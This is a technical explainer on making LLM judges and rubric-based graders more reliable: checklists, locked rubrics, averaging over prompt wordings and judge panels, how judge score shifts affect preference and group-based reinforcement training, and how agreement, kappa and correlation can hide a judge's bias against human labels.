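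A formula can also combine several judges' scores. In *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025) had ten judges score answers on different criteria, such as truthfulness and clarity. A fitted formula explained about 58% of the variation in preference scores, compared with 50% for a plain average. When the researchers made the judges harsher or more generous, the plain average lost up to 40% of its explanatory power, while the fitted formulas lost little. However, the preference scores came from a language model playing 14 characters, so the study provides no direct evidence about human raters. A formula can correct only for distortions present in the data used to fit it.

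### Breaking a criterion into yes-or-no checks

A checklist replaces one broad judgement with several narrow ones. For the wine-stain question, it might read:

```
1. Does the answer say to treat the stain before the wash?
2. Does it name something to treat the stain with?
3. Does it avoid any step that could set the stain?
```

The score is the number of yeses. An answer that says only "Treat the stain, then wash the shirt" gets two out of three because it doesn't name anything to treat the stain with. Each check leaves the judge less to interpret than a phrase such as "small gap", and one changed verdict moves the total by one point. A reviewer can also see which check caused a change.

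This need not take many more tokens. In tests by Hong and colleagues, a published checklist method called CheckEval used 0.7 to 1.5 times as many tokens as a plain scoring prompt. It agreed with people better than the plain prompt did in 9 of 16 combinations of judge and task, but did worse with all four judges on essays by learners of English. The judges were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and two Llama 3.1 models, all from 2024.

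A yes-or-no format doesn't by itself make a vague criterion stable. Subasic and colleagues found that judges gave the same verdict under every wording on 32% of items with yes-or-no questions, compared with 14% on longer scales. After correction for chance agreement, though, the yes-or-no questions were slightly less stable (kappa of 0.21 against 0.28). They asked whether a reply in a conversation was, for example, interesting or understandable, which is nearly as open to interpretation as a five-point score. Verdicts were more stable when judges checked an answer's accuracy against a known correct one, even on a five-point scale.

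A checklist therefore removes ambiguity only where its questions are concrete. The wording of each question can still matter, and any quality the list omits no longer counts toward the verdict.

### Locking the rubric as a specification

RULERS, the system that Hong and colleagues developed, combines a checklist with score adjustment and fixes the checklist in advance. It works in four steps:

1. A language model converts the rubric once into a specification with a few traits, 20 checklist items, descriptions of the score levels and rules about evidence. The system saves this with a digital fingerprint, which would reveal any later change, and uses it for every text in the task.
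2. A program splits each text into numbered sentences and paragraphs. The judge marks every item 0 (absent), 1 (partly present) or 2 (clearly present) and supplies evidence. Where an item calls for a quotation, a program checks that the words appear in the cited place.
3. The program turns the marks for each trait into a score. If five items get 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1, the total is 6 out of a possible 10, which becomes a 4 on a scale from 1 to 6.
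4. A formula fitted to 200 human-scored texts converts the trait scores and a few other measurements into a final score.

These are the weighted kappas for GPT-4o mini:

| Task | Plain prompt | Plain, adjusted | Checklist | Checklist, adjusted | RULERS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argumentative essays | 0.458 | 0.541 | 0.463 | 0.546 | 0.708 |
| Summaries | 0.328 | 0.366 | 0.274 | 0.389 | 0.398 |
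| Learner essays | 0.240 | 0.345 | 0.105 | 0.328 | 0.529 |
| Texts from data | 0.492 | 0.561 | 0.562 | 0.582 | 0.614 |

Once both have been adjusted, the checklist and the plain prompt perform similarly. RULERS does clearly better on the two essay tasks and only slightly better on the others. Part of its lead on essays may have little to do with the rubric. In the worked essay example, its final formula includes essay length, and longer essays often get higher marks. The formulas for the other methods used only those methods' own scores.

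To test the effect of wording, Hong and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini each rubric in its original form, in reverse order and in a paraphrase. They report that the weighted kappa of RULERS stayed relatively stable, while that of methods using the raw rubric shifted more. The difference was smaller on the texts from data, where the rubric was already short and clear. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because many scores can change while kappa stays similar. If the researchers refitted the final formula for each version of the rubric, the refitting would also have corrected for any shift in leniency.

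Locking prevents the judge from reading a slightly different rubric each time, but the locked version is still only one of many possible wordings, and any bias in it affects every verdict. When the team converted each rubric three times, the specification always had 20 items, but their mix varied. For summaries, the number of items that required a quoted sentence averaged about 12, with a standard deviation of 7. Each edit to the rubric requires a new conversion, which may change more than the edited clause.

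RULERS used 2.2 to 3.8 times as many tokens as the plain prompt. A developer can copy the least demanding part of the method by writing the checklist by hand, keeping it under version control and never letting a model rephrase it at run time.

### Repeating the same prompt

Running one prompt several times and taking the majority verdict reduces the judge's noise. Yagubyan measured how many runs this takes, using two small OpenAI judges at temperature 1. A single run matched the majority verdict of 50 runs 86.6% of the time. On average, it took three runs to match that verdict with 90% probability and 11 runs to match it with 95% probability. Clear cases needed only three runs to reach 95%. Close calls needed 15 runs to reach 90% and had not reached 95% even with 50, so a small fixed number of runs wastes money on clear cases and settles few close calls.

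Averaging scores also breaks ties. When Lail and Markham averaged eight runs of GPT-5.4 on RewardBench 2, ties for first place, which counted as errors, fell from 20.4% of questions to 4.5%. This probably explains much of the ten-point gain in accuracy. The eight runs cost only five times as much as one because the supplier charged for the input once. Eight runs of Claude Haiku 4.5 were more accurate than eight of GPT-5.4 (84.8% against 81.5%) at about a quarter of the price.

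However, repetition can't remove the effect of the prompt's wording. Take the earlier example of a judge that accepts an answer 60% of the time under prompt A and 40% of the time under prompt B. More runs bring each majority closer to what its own prompt favours:

| Runs of each prompt | Chance that A and B give different verdicts |
|---|---|
| 1 | 52% |
| 11 | 63% |
| 101 | 96% |

Repeating each prompt makes its verdict more dependable and shows more reliably where the prompts disagree. Repetition has no effect when the judge always gives the same verdict to the same prompt. In tests by Bellibatlu and colleagues, for example, the smallest Llama model's coherence scores were perfectly repeatable, yet rewording the prompt changed a third of them.

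### Averaging over orders and wordings

A developer has to vary the prompt to reduce its effect on verdicts. Xu and colleagues varied the order of the score levels, giving six open judges ten calls per item. They compared repeating one fixed order ten times, drawing ten orders at random, and using the ten balanced orders from their tests of position bias.

Balanced orders beat the fixed order in 8 of 12 comparisons of correlation with human scores and were never clearly worse. The largest gain, 0.083, was for GPT-OSS-20B, one of the judges with a strong position bias, while some other judges gained almost nothing. For the judges that benefited, three orders gave about two-thirds of the gain from ten, and five gave about 85%. Repeating the fixed order ten times at temperature zero gave only 8% of that gain. Random orders did about as well as balanced ones, with no clear difference in 10 of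 the 12 comparisons.

A short calculation explains this pattern. Divide a judge's error on an item into three independent parts:

- a shared part, which is the same under every version of the prompt
- a wording part, which varies from one version to another
- a noise part, which varies from one run to another

Let S, W and N be the variances of these parts, where variance is the average squared size of an error around its mean. Adding k independent errors multiplies the variance by k, and dividing the total by k to get an average divides the variance by k². The result is 1/k of the original variance. The shared part doesn't vary between calls, so averaging leaves it unchanged:

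```
One call:                       S + W + N
k runs of one prompt:           S + W + N/k
k prompts, one run of each:     S + W/k + N/k
```

Here are some invented values, with S = 0.5, W = 0.2 and N = 0.3:

| Calls | Remaining error variance |
|---|---|
| One prompt, one run | 1.00 |
| One prompt, nine runs | 0.73 |
| Three prompts, three runs each | 0.60 |
| Nine prompts, one run each | 0.56 |
| Unlimited prompts | 0.50 |

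Spreading nine calls across different prompts removes more error than repeating one prompt nine times, because it averages out the effect of wording as well as the noise. The formula also predicts that three prompts give 74% of the reduction available from ten, and that five give 89%. Xu and colleagues found similar figures, although they measured correlation instead of error variance.

Differences in wording can account for much of the variation in verdicts. Subasic and colleagues gave five judges, including GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-120B and Kimi K2.5, an original prompt and four rewrites of it. At a temperature near zero, repeated runs of one prompt agreed with a kappa of 0.89. Across the five wordings, the average fell to 0.40 in the results table and 0.24 in the text. Ten human annotators using the same reworded instructions reached 0.80.

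Some of the drop may reflect real differences in meaning. One original prompt asked whether a reply was understandable, while its rewrite asked whether the reply was "clear and easy to comprehend", arguably a higher standard. People rated the prompt pairs 76 out of 100 for similarity in meaning.

Averaging over all five wordings takes about five times as much compute as using one. Subasic and colleagues report that a selective version kept 86% of the gain in robustness (agreement between wordings) with about twice the compute of a single prompt. Greater agreement doesn't guarantee more accurate verdicts.

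A variant with only one call per item randomizes the order of the score levels each time. Individual scores stay as noisy as before and may become less repeatable, but a bias toward the last level listed no longer raises every score.

Averaging across wordings leaves any effect they share, which matters most when they bias scores in the same direction. If three wordings raise the average score by 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 points, averaging their results still raises it by 0.3. Rewrites of one rubric normally keep all its clauses, so an instruction to accept doubtful answers will bias every version the same way. Adding more rewrites will make the size of that bias vary less but won't reduce it.

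### Panels of different judges

Using extra models instead of extra prompts is usually the most expensive option, because it adds suppliers to manage as well as calls. If the models make different mistakes, a majority vote could cancel them out.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much the errors of nine judges from seven companies overlapped. The judges included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. For each of 1,000 pairs of sentences, they decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label was the majority view of 100 people. The judges' errors overlapped heavily, with an average correlation of 0.391 between any two judges.

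The shared-error formula turns this into a number of independent votes. If each judge's error variance is 1 and the correlation is c, the shared part is c and the rest is 1 − c. The average of k judges then has a variance of c + (1 − c)/k, while k independent judges would have a variance of 1/k. The panel is therefore worth this many independent judges:

effective votes = 1 ÷ (c + (1 − c)/k)

For nine judges, c + (1 − c)/k is 0.391 + 0.609/9, or 0.459, and its reciprocal is 2.18 effective votes. Five judges give 1.95. Adding more similar judges cannot raise the total above 1 ÷ 0.391, or about 2.6.

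The panel of nine judges was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and its best member on 71.8%. On two other collections, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. When all nine judges agreed, they were still wrong on 9% of the pairs. More elaborate vote weighting closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved.

People disagree on many of these sentence pairs, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings. The task also has no rubric. But Kohli found almost the same result, 2.0 effective votes, on pairs of answers from RewardBench.

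A panel of judges may do more to reduce sensitivity to wording than to improve accuracy. In *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025), removing the list of valid scores from the prompt moved about 30% of individual judges' scores by one point but hardly changed the jury's combined scores. The safety study by Weng and colleagues also suggests that a panel can reduce this sensitivity, because different judges mostly changed their verdicts on different records, and a majority vote can absorb such scattered changes. But a vote can't correct a shift that all the judges share. When the researchers switched from a strict policy to a lenient one, nearly every changed verdict went from unsafe to safe, whichever model was judging.

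The choice of judges can matter more than their number. Correlations between pairs of judges in Kohli's panel ranged from 0.16 to 0.60. By the same formula, two judges with a correlation of 0.16 provide 1.72 effective votes, slightly more than three average members of the panel (1.68), while two with a correlation of 0.60 provide only 1.25. A developer can measure these correlations on human-labelled items before paying for a panel, but should also check each judge's accuracy, since a poor judge may correlate weakly with the others because it makes more mistakes the others don't.

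## Which score shifts change a model trained on them

AI feedback training uses a judge's scores to compare answers to the same question. An edit to the judge prompt that raises every answer's score may therefore have no effect on the trained model, while a smaller edit that favours some answers over others can change what the model learns.

In preference training, the developer uses the scores to form pairs of answers. The higher-scoring answer in each pair becomes the preferred one, and training raises the model's probability of writing it relative to the other. In the simplest version, the size of the score gap doesn't affect training.

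In group-based reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to a question, often 8 or 16, and the judge scores them all. A common version called GRPO compares each score with the rest of its group. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, use this formula:

normalized reward = (score − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Training then makes answers with a positive normalized reward more likely and answers with a negative one less likely.

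### Adding the same amount to every score

Suppose a model writes four answers to the wine-stain question, and an edit to the rubric raises every score by one point:

| Answer | Score before | Score after | Normalized reward before | Normalized reward after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 5 | 1.34 | 1.34 |
| B | 3 | 4 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| C | 2 | 3 | −0.45 | −0.45 |
| D | 1 | 2 | −1.34 | −1.34 |

If an edit to the judge prompt raises the scores of all four answers by one point, the group average also rises by one point, so each answer's distance from the average stays the same. The same answer also wins each of the six pairs. A model trained on either those distances or the pairwise winners therefore learns exactly what it would have learned without the edit.

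The size of the shift can even differ between questions. If an edit adds a point to every answer about medicines and nothing to other answers, the shift still cancels, because each answer is compared only with other answers to the same question.

Few edits are this uniform, though. The shortened scale anchor in the earlier example raised two of six answers from 3 to 4 and left the rest unchanged. Pair labels depend only on the order of the scores, which stayed the same, so every label would too. But group rewards also depend on the spacing between scores. The normalized reward of those two answers would rise from −0.11 to 0.33, and group-based training would start to encourage answers with a missing step.

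### Ties at the top of the scale

If the edit had made the judge two points more generous, answers A and B would both have scored the maximum of 5, C would have scored 4, and D would have scored 3. The normalized rewards would be 0.90, 0.90, −0.30 and −1.51. The model would no longer learn that A is better than B, and a developer making preference pairs would have to drop the A–B pair or pick a winner arbitrarily. A rise of four points would give every answer a 5, and the model would learn nothing from the group.

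Ties at the top of the scale therefore mostly remove information about which answers are excellent rather than just good. Some judges, such as the Qwen3 models that scored most mathematics solutions close to 10, are already close to producing such ties before the prompt is edited.

How much this harms training is less clear. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) reports that a perfectly accurate reward that varied little between answers improved a model more slowly than some less accurate rewards. Dividing scores by their standard deviation can enlarge small gaps between them, but it can't separate equal scores.

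Zhang and colleagues counted ties during training. When GPT-OSS-20B gave only a true-or-false verdict on each medical criterion, 69% of answer pairs from one model tied, and 39% of groups were uninformative because every answer received the same reward. When it wrote a critique first, the figures were 35% and 6%. Yet the two trained models scored almost the same on HealthBench, at 0.262 and 0.261. The additional uninformative groups did no visible harm in this case, though the tie counts come from one training run per format.

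### A pass mark that moves

Some rewards depend on a threshold. If an answer earns 1 for a score of at least 4 and 0 otherwise, the one-point rise no longer cancels:

| Answer | Reward before | Reward after | Normalized reward before | Normalized reward after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1.73 | 1.00 |
| B | 0 | 1 | −0.58 | 1.00 |
| C | 0 | 0 | −0.58 | −1.00 |
| D | 0 | 0 | −0.58 | −1.00 |

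Training would have made B less likely, and now makes it more likely.

A pass mark may also be part of a longer reward formula, where it is easy to overlook. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) sets the whole reward to zero if an essential criterion scores below 0.5, so a drop from 0.5 to 0.4 on that criterion can cancel the credit for all the others.

Where the pass mark is set can affect the trained model. In *AdvancedIF* (2025), a model rewarded only for meeting every criterion scored 58.1 on an instruction-following test. A model rewarded for the share of criteria it met scored 53.6, and one trained on an even mix of the two rewards scored 55.7. The stricter reward may also have matched how the test counts success.

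An all-or-nothing reward makes each verdict matter more. If an answer meets nine of ten criteria and an edit flips the verdict on the tenth, a fractional reward rises from 0.9 to 1, but an all-or-nothing reward rises from 0 to 1.

### Criteria weighed against each other

Now suppose that the original four scores combined two criteria, with accuracy counting for three-quarters and detail for one-quarter. An edit gives the two equal weight:

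| Answer | Accuracy | Detail | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The average score is 2.5 both times, so a developer who monitored only the average would not notice the change. But the normalized reward of C, which is detailed and wrong, rises from −0.45 to 0.58, while A's falls from 1.34 to 0.58, so training now encourages both equally.

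In practice, changing the weights has often made less difference than this. Gunjal and colleagues trained one model with labels marking each criterion's importance, which scored 37.2% on part of HealthBench, and another without them, which scored 38.8%. In *RUBAS* (2026), which trained AI agents to behave safely, weights written by the judge and a fixed set of weights gave safety scores within 3 points of each other. New weights matter most when answers trade one criterion off against another, as A and C do, because an answer that is best on every criterion wins under any weights.

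*Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports that a method that gives more weight to the most informative criteria did worse than leaving the weights unchanged on tests unlike the training data.

The way criteria combine may matter more than their weights. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes models trained on medical questions using criteria that were identical word for word, with different rules for turning verdicts into a reward. DeepSeek-V4-Pro then graded the models on HealthBench's detailed criteria for each question (coverage) and on separate criteria that physicians had written about whether the answer made the right decision for the user (appropriateness):

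| Reward used to train Qwen3-4B | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum of the criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum with new weights | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Groups of criteria that must all be met | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| One overall score | 34.9 | 36.7 |

Under a weighted sum, an answer can make up for a missed critical point by meeting several easy criteria. The researchers found this incentive by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 cases. Naming an extra item without analysing it raised the summed reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. After training on this reward, the model wrote answers four times as long and often made the important decision hard to find. No rule in the table brought appropriateness back to the untrained level, so the rule for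 combining criteria explains only part of the loss.

### When the top answer changes

Best-of-N selection keeps only the highest-scoring answer, so a score shift matters when it changes which answer comes first. Xu and colleagues measured how often this happens when the order of the score levels changes. Six open judges scored four candidates for each prompt. The team ranked the candidates once by their scores with the levels listed from 1 to 5, and once by their average scores over ten orders.

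The top candidate changed on 27% of prompts on average, with a range of 15% to 41% across judges and datasets. Even GPT-OSS-120B, which had very little overall preference for any list position, chose a different winner on 21% to 38% of prompts. A system that returns the top-scored answer could therefore show users a different answer about a quarter of the time after a seemingly cosmetic change.

These figures may overstate the effect. At temperature zero, repeating one order gives mostly whole-number scores, so candidates will often tie for first place. Averaging over ten orders separates many of them. The study does not report how it broke ties, and it does not compare two runs of the same prompt.

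A different winner also matters little if the top two answers are about equally good, and selection can be worthwhile even with an imperfect judge. When Zhang and colleagues had judges pick the best of four answers, a separate grader scored the chosen answers 7.8 points higher on average than single answers. Picking the best of 40 raised the gain to 17.2 points. Their program broke ties by keeping the answer written first, so if a judge had given every answer full marks, the program would always have chosen the first one.

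### Whether a more accurate judge trains a better model

Developers usually choose a judge by its agreement with trusted labels. In September 2026, Zhang and colleagues tested whether judges that agree more with those labels also train better models. They used group-based reinforcement learning on two small models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen3-1.7B, with eight answers per question. The judge, either Qwen2.5-3B or GPT-OSS-20B, supplied the rewards, and the team changed one feature of its format at a time. GPT-OSS-120B then graded the trained models on two medical and two scientific test sets.

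| Change of format | Judge | Judge's accuracy | Trained model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating from 0 to 10 instead of true or false | Qwen2.5-3B | Higher in 3 of 4 settings | Higher in 3 of 8 comparisons |
| Rating from 0 to 10 instead of true or false | GPT-OSS-20B | Lower in 4 of 4 | Higher in 7 of 8 |
| Verdict before critique, against critique first or no critique | Both | Highest in 5 of 8 | Highest or joint highest in 12 of 16 |
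| All criteria in one call instead of separate calls | Both | Lower in 7 of 8 | Higher in 6 of 16 |

Accuracy and training results broadly agree for the last two changes, but point in opposite directions for ratings with both judges. Ratings produced fewer ties with both judges, which may explain why they trained better models with GPT-OSS-20B despite being less accurate, but they usually did not help with Qwen2.5-3B.

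Many of the differences are small. With GPT-OSS-20B as judge, for example, one model's HealthBench score was 0.164 with ratings and 0.158 with true-or-false verdicts, and repeated runs with true-or-false verdicts varied by 0.014. The accuracy figures again rest on other models' labels. They also mean something different for each format, because a rating that is one point off counts as 90% correct, while a true-or-false verdict is either right or wrong. The study gives good reason not to choose a training judge on accuracy alone, but its evidence for preferring any one format is weak.

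Accuracy was a better guide in a test that kept the format fixed. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, trained an agent to operate a phone, using a verdict of success or failure as the reward:

| Source of the reward | Trained agent's best success rate | Accuracy | Share of successes accepted | Share of accepted attempts that had succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
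| Rule-based checker | 54.6% | 94.6% | 87.2% | 98.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 45.4% | 92.2% | 93.6% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.6% | 88.8% | 75.6% | 93.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 39.9% | 88.8% | 93.6% | 80.2% |

GPT-5.2 and Qwen were equally accurate, but GPT-5.2 more often rejected successes and Qwen more often accepted failures. The agent trained with GPT-5.2 did slightly better at its best point, which may be because rewarding failures harms training more than missing successes does. But the two agents tied on the full set of tasks at the end of training, so the evidence for this is weak.

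Changing the judge can also change the trained model a lot, even when the rubric stays the same. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with five different judges, and its HealthBench score rose from 0.257 before training to between 0.296 and 0.339, depending on the judge. Averaging the scores of two judges gave 0.307, between the results for each judge alone. The team then took the roughly 5% of answers on which the two judges disagreed most and replaced each one's reward with the group average. This makes the normalized reward zero, so the disputed score isn't used to update the model. The HealthBench score rose to 0.347, though the team had tried several disagreement thresholds and reported the best result.

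### Models trained on two versions of a rubric

Almost no published study compares a model trained on labels from an original rubric with one trained on labels from a reworded version. The clearest exception is *Rubrics as an Attack Surface* (Ding, Pang and colleagues, 2026), which found that a shift in the judge's preferences carried over into the trained models.

The compute needed for training is probably one reason. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) compares judges by having each pick the best of eight answers in a knockout tournament, because training a separate model with each judge would have required several full runs. A tournament shows which answers a judge would reward, but not how a model changes as it learns to write more of them.

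A team that does train both models needs an independent way to grade them. If it graded both with the edited rubric, the model trained on that rubric would have an advantage even if its answers were worse. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), models trained with small Qwen3 judges eventually earned very high scores from those judges. But GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger judge, gave the same models lower scores as training continued, and the scores fell most steeply for models trained with non-reasoning judges.

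## Checking a judge against human labels

Few teams have the resources to train a model on each version of a rubric to see what an edit does, so they usually measure the judge's agreement with human labels instead. High agreement shows that the judge mostly returns the verdicts people would. It doesn't show whether the remaining errors tend in one direction, which would make the judge's labels biased.

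### Adding errors and subtracting them

Among n items, let FA be the number of false accepts, FR the number of false rejects, and AA the number of answers that the judge and people both accept. The judge then accepts AA + FA answers, and people accept AA + FR. Disagreement is the share of items with an error of either kind. Bias is the judge's acceptance rate minus the human rate, so AA cancels:

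```
disagreement = (FA + FR) / n
bias         = (AA + FA) / n − (AA + FR) / n = (FA − FR) / n
```

If disagreement stays at 12%, the bias can range from +12 points, when every error is a false accept, to −12 points, when every error is a false reject.

The exemplar experiment by Ahmad and colleagues shows how much this can matter. Here are their four prompts on the 200 human-labelled NExT-QA answers, with agreement and kappa worked out from the error counts:

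| Exemplars that accept | False accepts | False rejects | Agreement | Kappa | Bias (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 33 | 30 | 68.5% | 0.36 | +1.5 |
| 2 of 4, first set | 40 | 42 | 59.0% | 0.17 | −1.0 |
| 2 of 4, second set | 33 | 36 | 65.5% | 0.30 | −1.5 |
| 3 of 4 | 66 | 7 | 63.5% | 0.20 | +29.5 |

Kappa is no better than agreement here, because both rank the accept-heavy prompt third, ahead of a balanced one. The accept-heavy prompt stands out only in the last column.

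Disputed labels can't fully explain the bias. Even if all 30 answers on which the two annotators disagreed counted as acceptances, the human total would rise from 113 to at most 143, still below the 172 that the judge accepted.

This judge was poor under every prompt, but errors can be just as one-sided when a judge mostly agrees with humans. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a test of legal question answering, a judge agreed with human raters on 88.3% of GPT-4o's answers. It wrongly rejected 10.8% and wrongly accepted 0.9%, a bias of −9.9 points. If every error had been a wrong rejection, the bias would have been −11.7. Using the judge's acceptance rate as GPT-4o's accuracy would have given 62.1% instead of 72.0%.

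### What high agreement rules out

Agreement is still worth measuring. The bias can't be larger than the disagreement rate, so a judge that matches people on 97% of a set of items has a bias of at most 3 points on that set. Low agreement also shows that a judge is bad. All four NExT-QA prompts fail this check, because their best kappa is 0.36, while the two annotators reached 0.69 with each other.

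*EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable AI behaviour, has a more reassuring result. Its judge matched six annotators on 86.7% of labels (kappa 0.71), and pairs of annotators matched each other on 88.9% (kappa 0.76). This is good evidence that the judge and the annotators read the rubric in roughly the same way, though the judge could still have a bias of up to 13.3 points. How much bias is acceptable depends on the use. A 3-point bias may not matter to a team that filters out obvious failures, but it could decide a comparison between two systems that are a point apart.

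The limit on bias also holds only for answers like those in the test set. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) works through a judge that accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones. If a share t of a system's answers is correct, the judge's expected acceptance rate is:

```
0.9 × t + 0.3 × (1 − t) = 0.3 + 0.6 × t
```

The judge gives a score of 75% to a system that is right 75% of the time, so a test set in which 75% of the answers are right would show no bias. But it gives 60% to a system that is right half the time and 84% to one that is right 90% of the time. It scores the weaker system too high and the stronger one too low, which shrinks the gap between them from 40 points to 24.

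A developer who has measured both rates can reverse the calculation: t = (acceptance rate − 0.3) ÷ 0.6. The formula assumes that the rates are the same for every system. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) advises against taking that for granted and warns that a small leftover bias can produce a false winner when two systems are nearly tied.

### What kappa misses

Kappa is good at exposing a judge that accepts nearly everything. Suppose people accept 90 answers out of 100, and three invented judges assess the same answers:

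| | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed answers caught | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Good answers rejected | 0 of 90 | 0 of 90 | 6 of 90 |
| Agreement | 90% | 92% | 92% |
| Kappa | 0 | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Bias (points) | +10 | +8 | −4 |

Judge B is realistic. *Beyond Consensus* (2025), as cited by Ahmad and colleagues, describes judges that accepted most valid answers but rejected fewer than a quarter of the invalid ones.

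However, kappa does not show whether a judge is too lenient or too strict. In the common case where people accept half the items, the direction of the errors has no effect on kappa. If the judge accepts a share a, chance agreement is 0.5a + 0.5(1 − a), which is 0.5 whatever a is. Kappa then reduces to 1 − 2 × the disagreement rate. At 86% agreement it is 0.72, whether the errors are all false accepts or split evenly between false accepts and false rejects.

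Kappa also depends on how common each label is. A judge that correctly labels 90% of good answers and 90% of flawed ones has a kappa of 0.80 when half the answers are good, but only 0.43 when 95% are. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends averaging the two rates, which gives 90% in both cases. But a judge that correctly labels 99% of good answers and 81% of flawed ones also averages 90%, so reporting both rates is more informative than reporting only their average.

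Published agreement rates and kappas may not be directly comparable, because they can treat ties differently. *Reliability without Validity* reports that 21 judges tested in spring 2026 agreed with human preferences on 79% to 85% of MT-Bench pairs, with kappas of only 0.38 to 0.51. Much of that gap probably comes from ties, which the agreement figures leave out and the kappas apparently include. The paper attributes the gap to chance agreement, but if chance agreement is about one in three, as it suggests, 85% agreement gives a kappa of 0.78.

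### What correlation misses

Rank correlation doesn't change when a judge's scores shift but the answers stay in the same order. Pearson's correlation uses each score's distance from the average, so it also doesn't change when a judge scores every answer too high by the same amount.

Two judges in *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025) come close to this case. Across 595 items, the scores of DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash correlated at 0.895, but Gemini's averaged 0.122 higher. The per-item differences had a standard deviation of 0.090, less than the average gap. Correlation can also stay about the same while some scores rise and others fall, as when reversing the list of score levels changed 24% of GPT-4o's scores.

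Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated judges with biases like those of real ones, such as a preference for longer answers, and had them score two equally good sets of answers. A standard significance test should wrongly find a difference about 5% of the time. With accept-or-reject verdicts, it did so about 37% of the time in one case where kappa was 0.81. On rating scales, false findings were most common when a version of kappa for scores was between 0.80 and 0.90, a range usually called "almost perfect" agreement.

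This probably happens because the scatter in a noisy judge's verdicts hides bias that would look like a real difference in a more precise judge. The size of the risk depends on the biases built into the simulation, and it stayed at 5% for simulated judges without bias.

Arawjo recommends a correction called prediction-powered inference, which in its simplest form is:

```
corrected average = judge's average over all items
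                  + average of (human score − judge's score) over labelled items
```

For accept-or-reject verdicts, the second line is the judge's bias with its sign reversed. Suppose a judge accepts 67% of 1,000 answers, and people also label 100 of those answers. If the judge accepts 66 of the 100 and people accept 60, the judge's rate is 6 percentage points too high on that sample, so the corrected rate for all 1,000 is 67% minus 6 points, or 61%.

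The human-labelled items have to be a random sample. They also have to be separate from any items that the developer used to improve the prompt, even informally, because a prompt adjusted to fit certain labels will seem less biased on them than it is. Arawjo advises at least 30 labels per condition. A better judge makes those labels go further:

```
effective labels = labels / (1 − r² × (1 − labels / items))
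```

Here r is the correlation between the judge's scores and human scores. If 100 of 1,000 items have human labels and r² is 0.4, the corrected estimate is about as precise as one from 156 human labels alone.

### Separating consistency from agreement

A judge can disagree with people because it scores erratically, or because it scores steadily by a different standard. Choi and colleagues separate these causes with item response theory, which exam designers use to estimate students' ability and questions' difficulty from the same marks. In their version, the texts take the place of the students, and variants of the judge prompt take the place of the questions. The chance that a text gets a score of at least k is:

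```
1 / (1 + exp(−a × (q − b_k)))
```

The text's quality, q, is the same under every variant. Each variant has its own threshold b_k for each score, and its own value of a, which measures how sharply it separates good texts from bad ones. Suppose a is 2 and the threshold for a 4 is 0.5. A text of quality 0.5 has a 50% chance of scoring at least 4. If a rewording lowers the threshold to 0, the chance rises to 73%. A more lenient prompt has lower thresholds, and a noisier one has a smaller a.

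The team gave seven judges, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two Llama 4 models, prompts with added typos, line breaks or synonyms. The first stage of the test needs no human labels. A judge passes on a criterion if two conditions hold:

- The spread of estimated quality among texts with the same score varies by less than 10% between variants.
- At least 70% of the variation in estimated quality reflects differences between texts and not estimation error.

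No judge passed on every criterion.

The second stage compares the judge's scores with human scores. On the fluency of summaries, GPT-4o passed the first stage easily, with 6% variation and a reliability of 0.90, but the gap in estimated quality between its highest-scored and lowest-scored texts was 1.63 times the human gap. On images, the judges' reliability was between 0.80 and 0.96, but their scores had almost no correlation with human scores.

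Choi and colleagues also measure the distance between the judge's distribution of estimated quality and the human one. This measure doesn't compare the estimates text by text, so a judge that ranked the texts in exactly the reverse of the human order could still have a distance of zero. To see whether a rewording made the judge more lenient or stricter, a developer has to look at the thresholds, because none of the summary measures shows this.

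*Reliability without Validity* found the same gap between reliability and validity with a simpler method. At temperature zero, Qwen3-8B had a repeat reliability of 0.992, but it chose the answer in one position about 69% of the time, even though every pair appeared in both orders.

### When people disagree

Human labels are a less reliable standard than an agreement figure suggests. Feng and colleagues had 20 graduate students compare pairs of answers, with different students seeing each pair in opposite orders. The students' preferences conflicted on 14.5% of pairs when the answers came from models of varied ability, and on 33.2% when one model had written all the answers.

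People may disagree about what matters most even when they see the same strengths and faults. In *JudgeProfile* (2026), raters agreed on 92% of single-attribute comparisons but on only 62% of overall winners. These figures aren't typical, because they come from 23 cases, nearly all chosen for disagreement.

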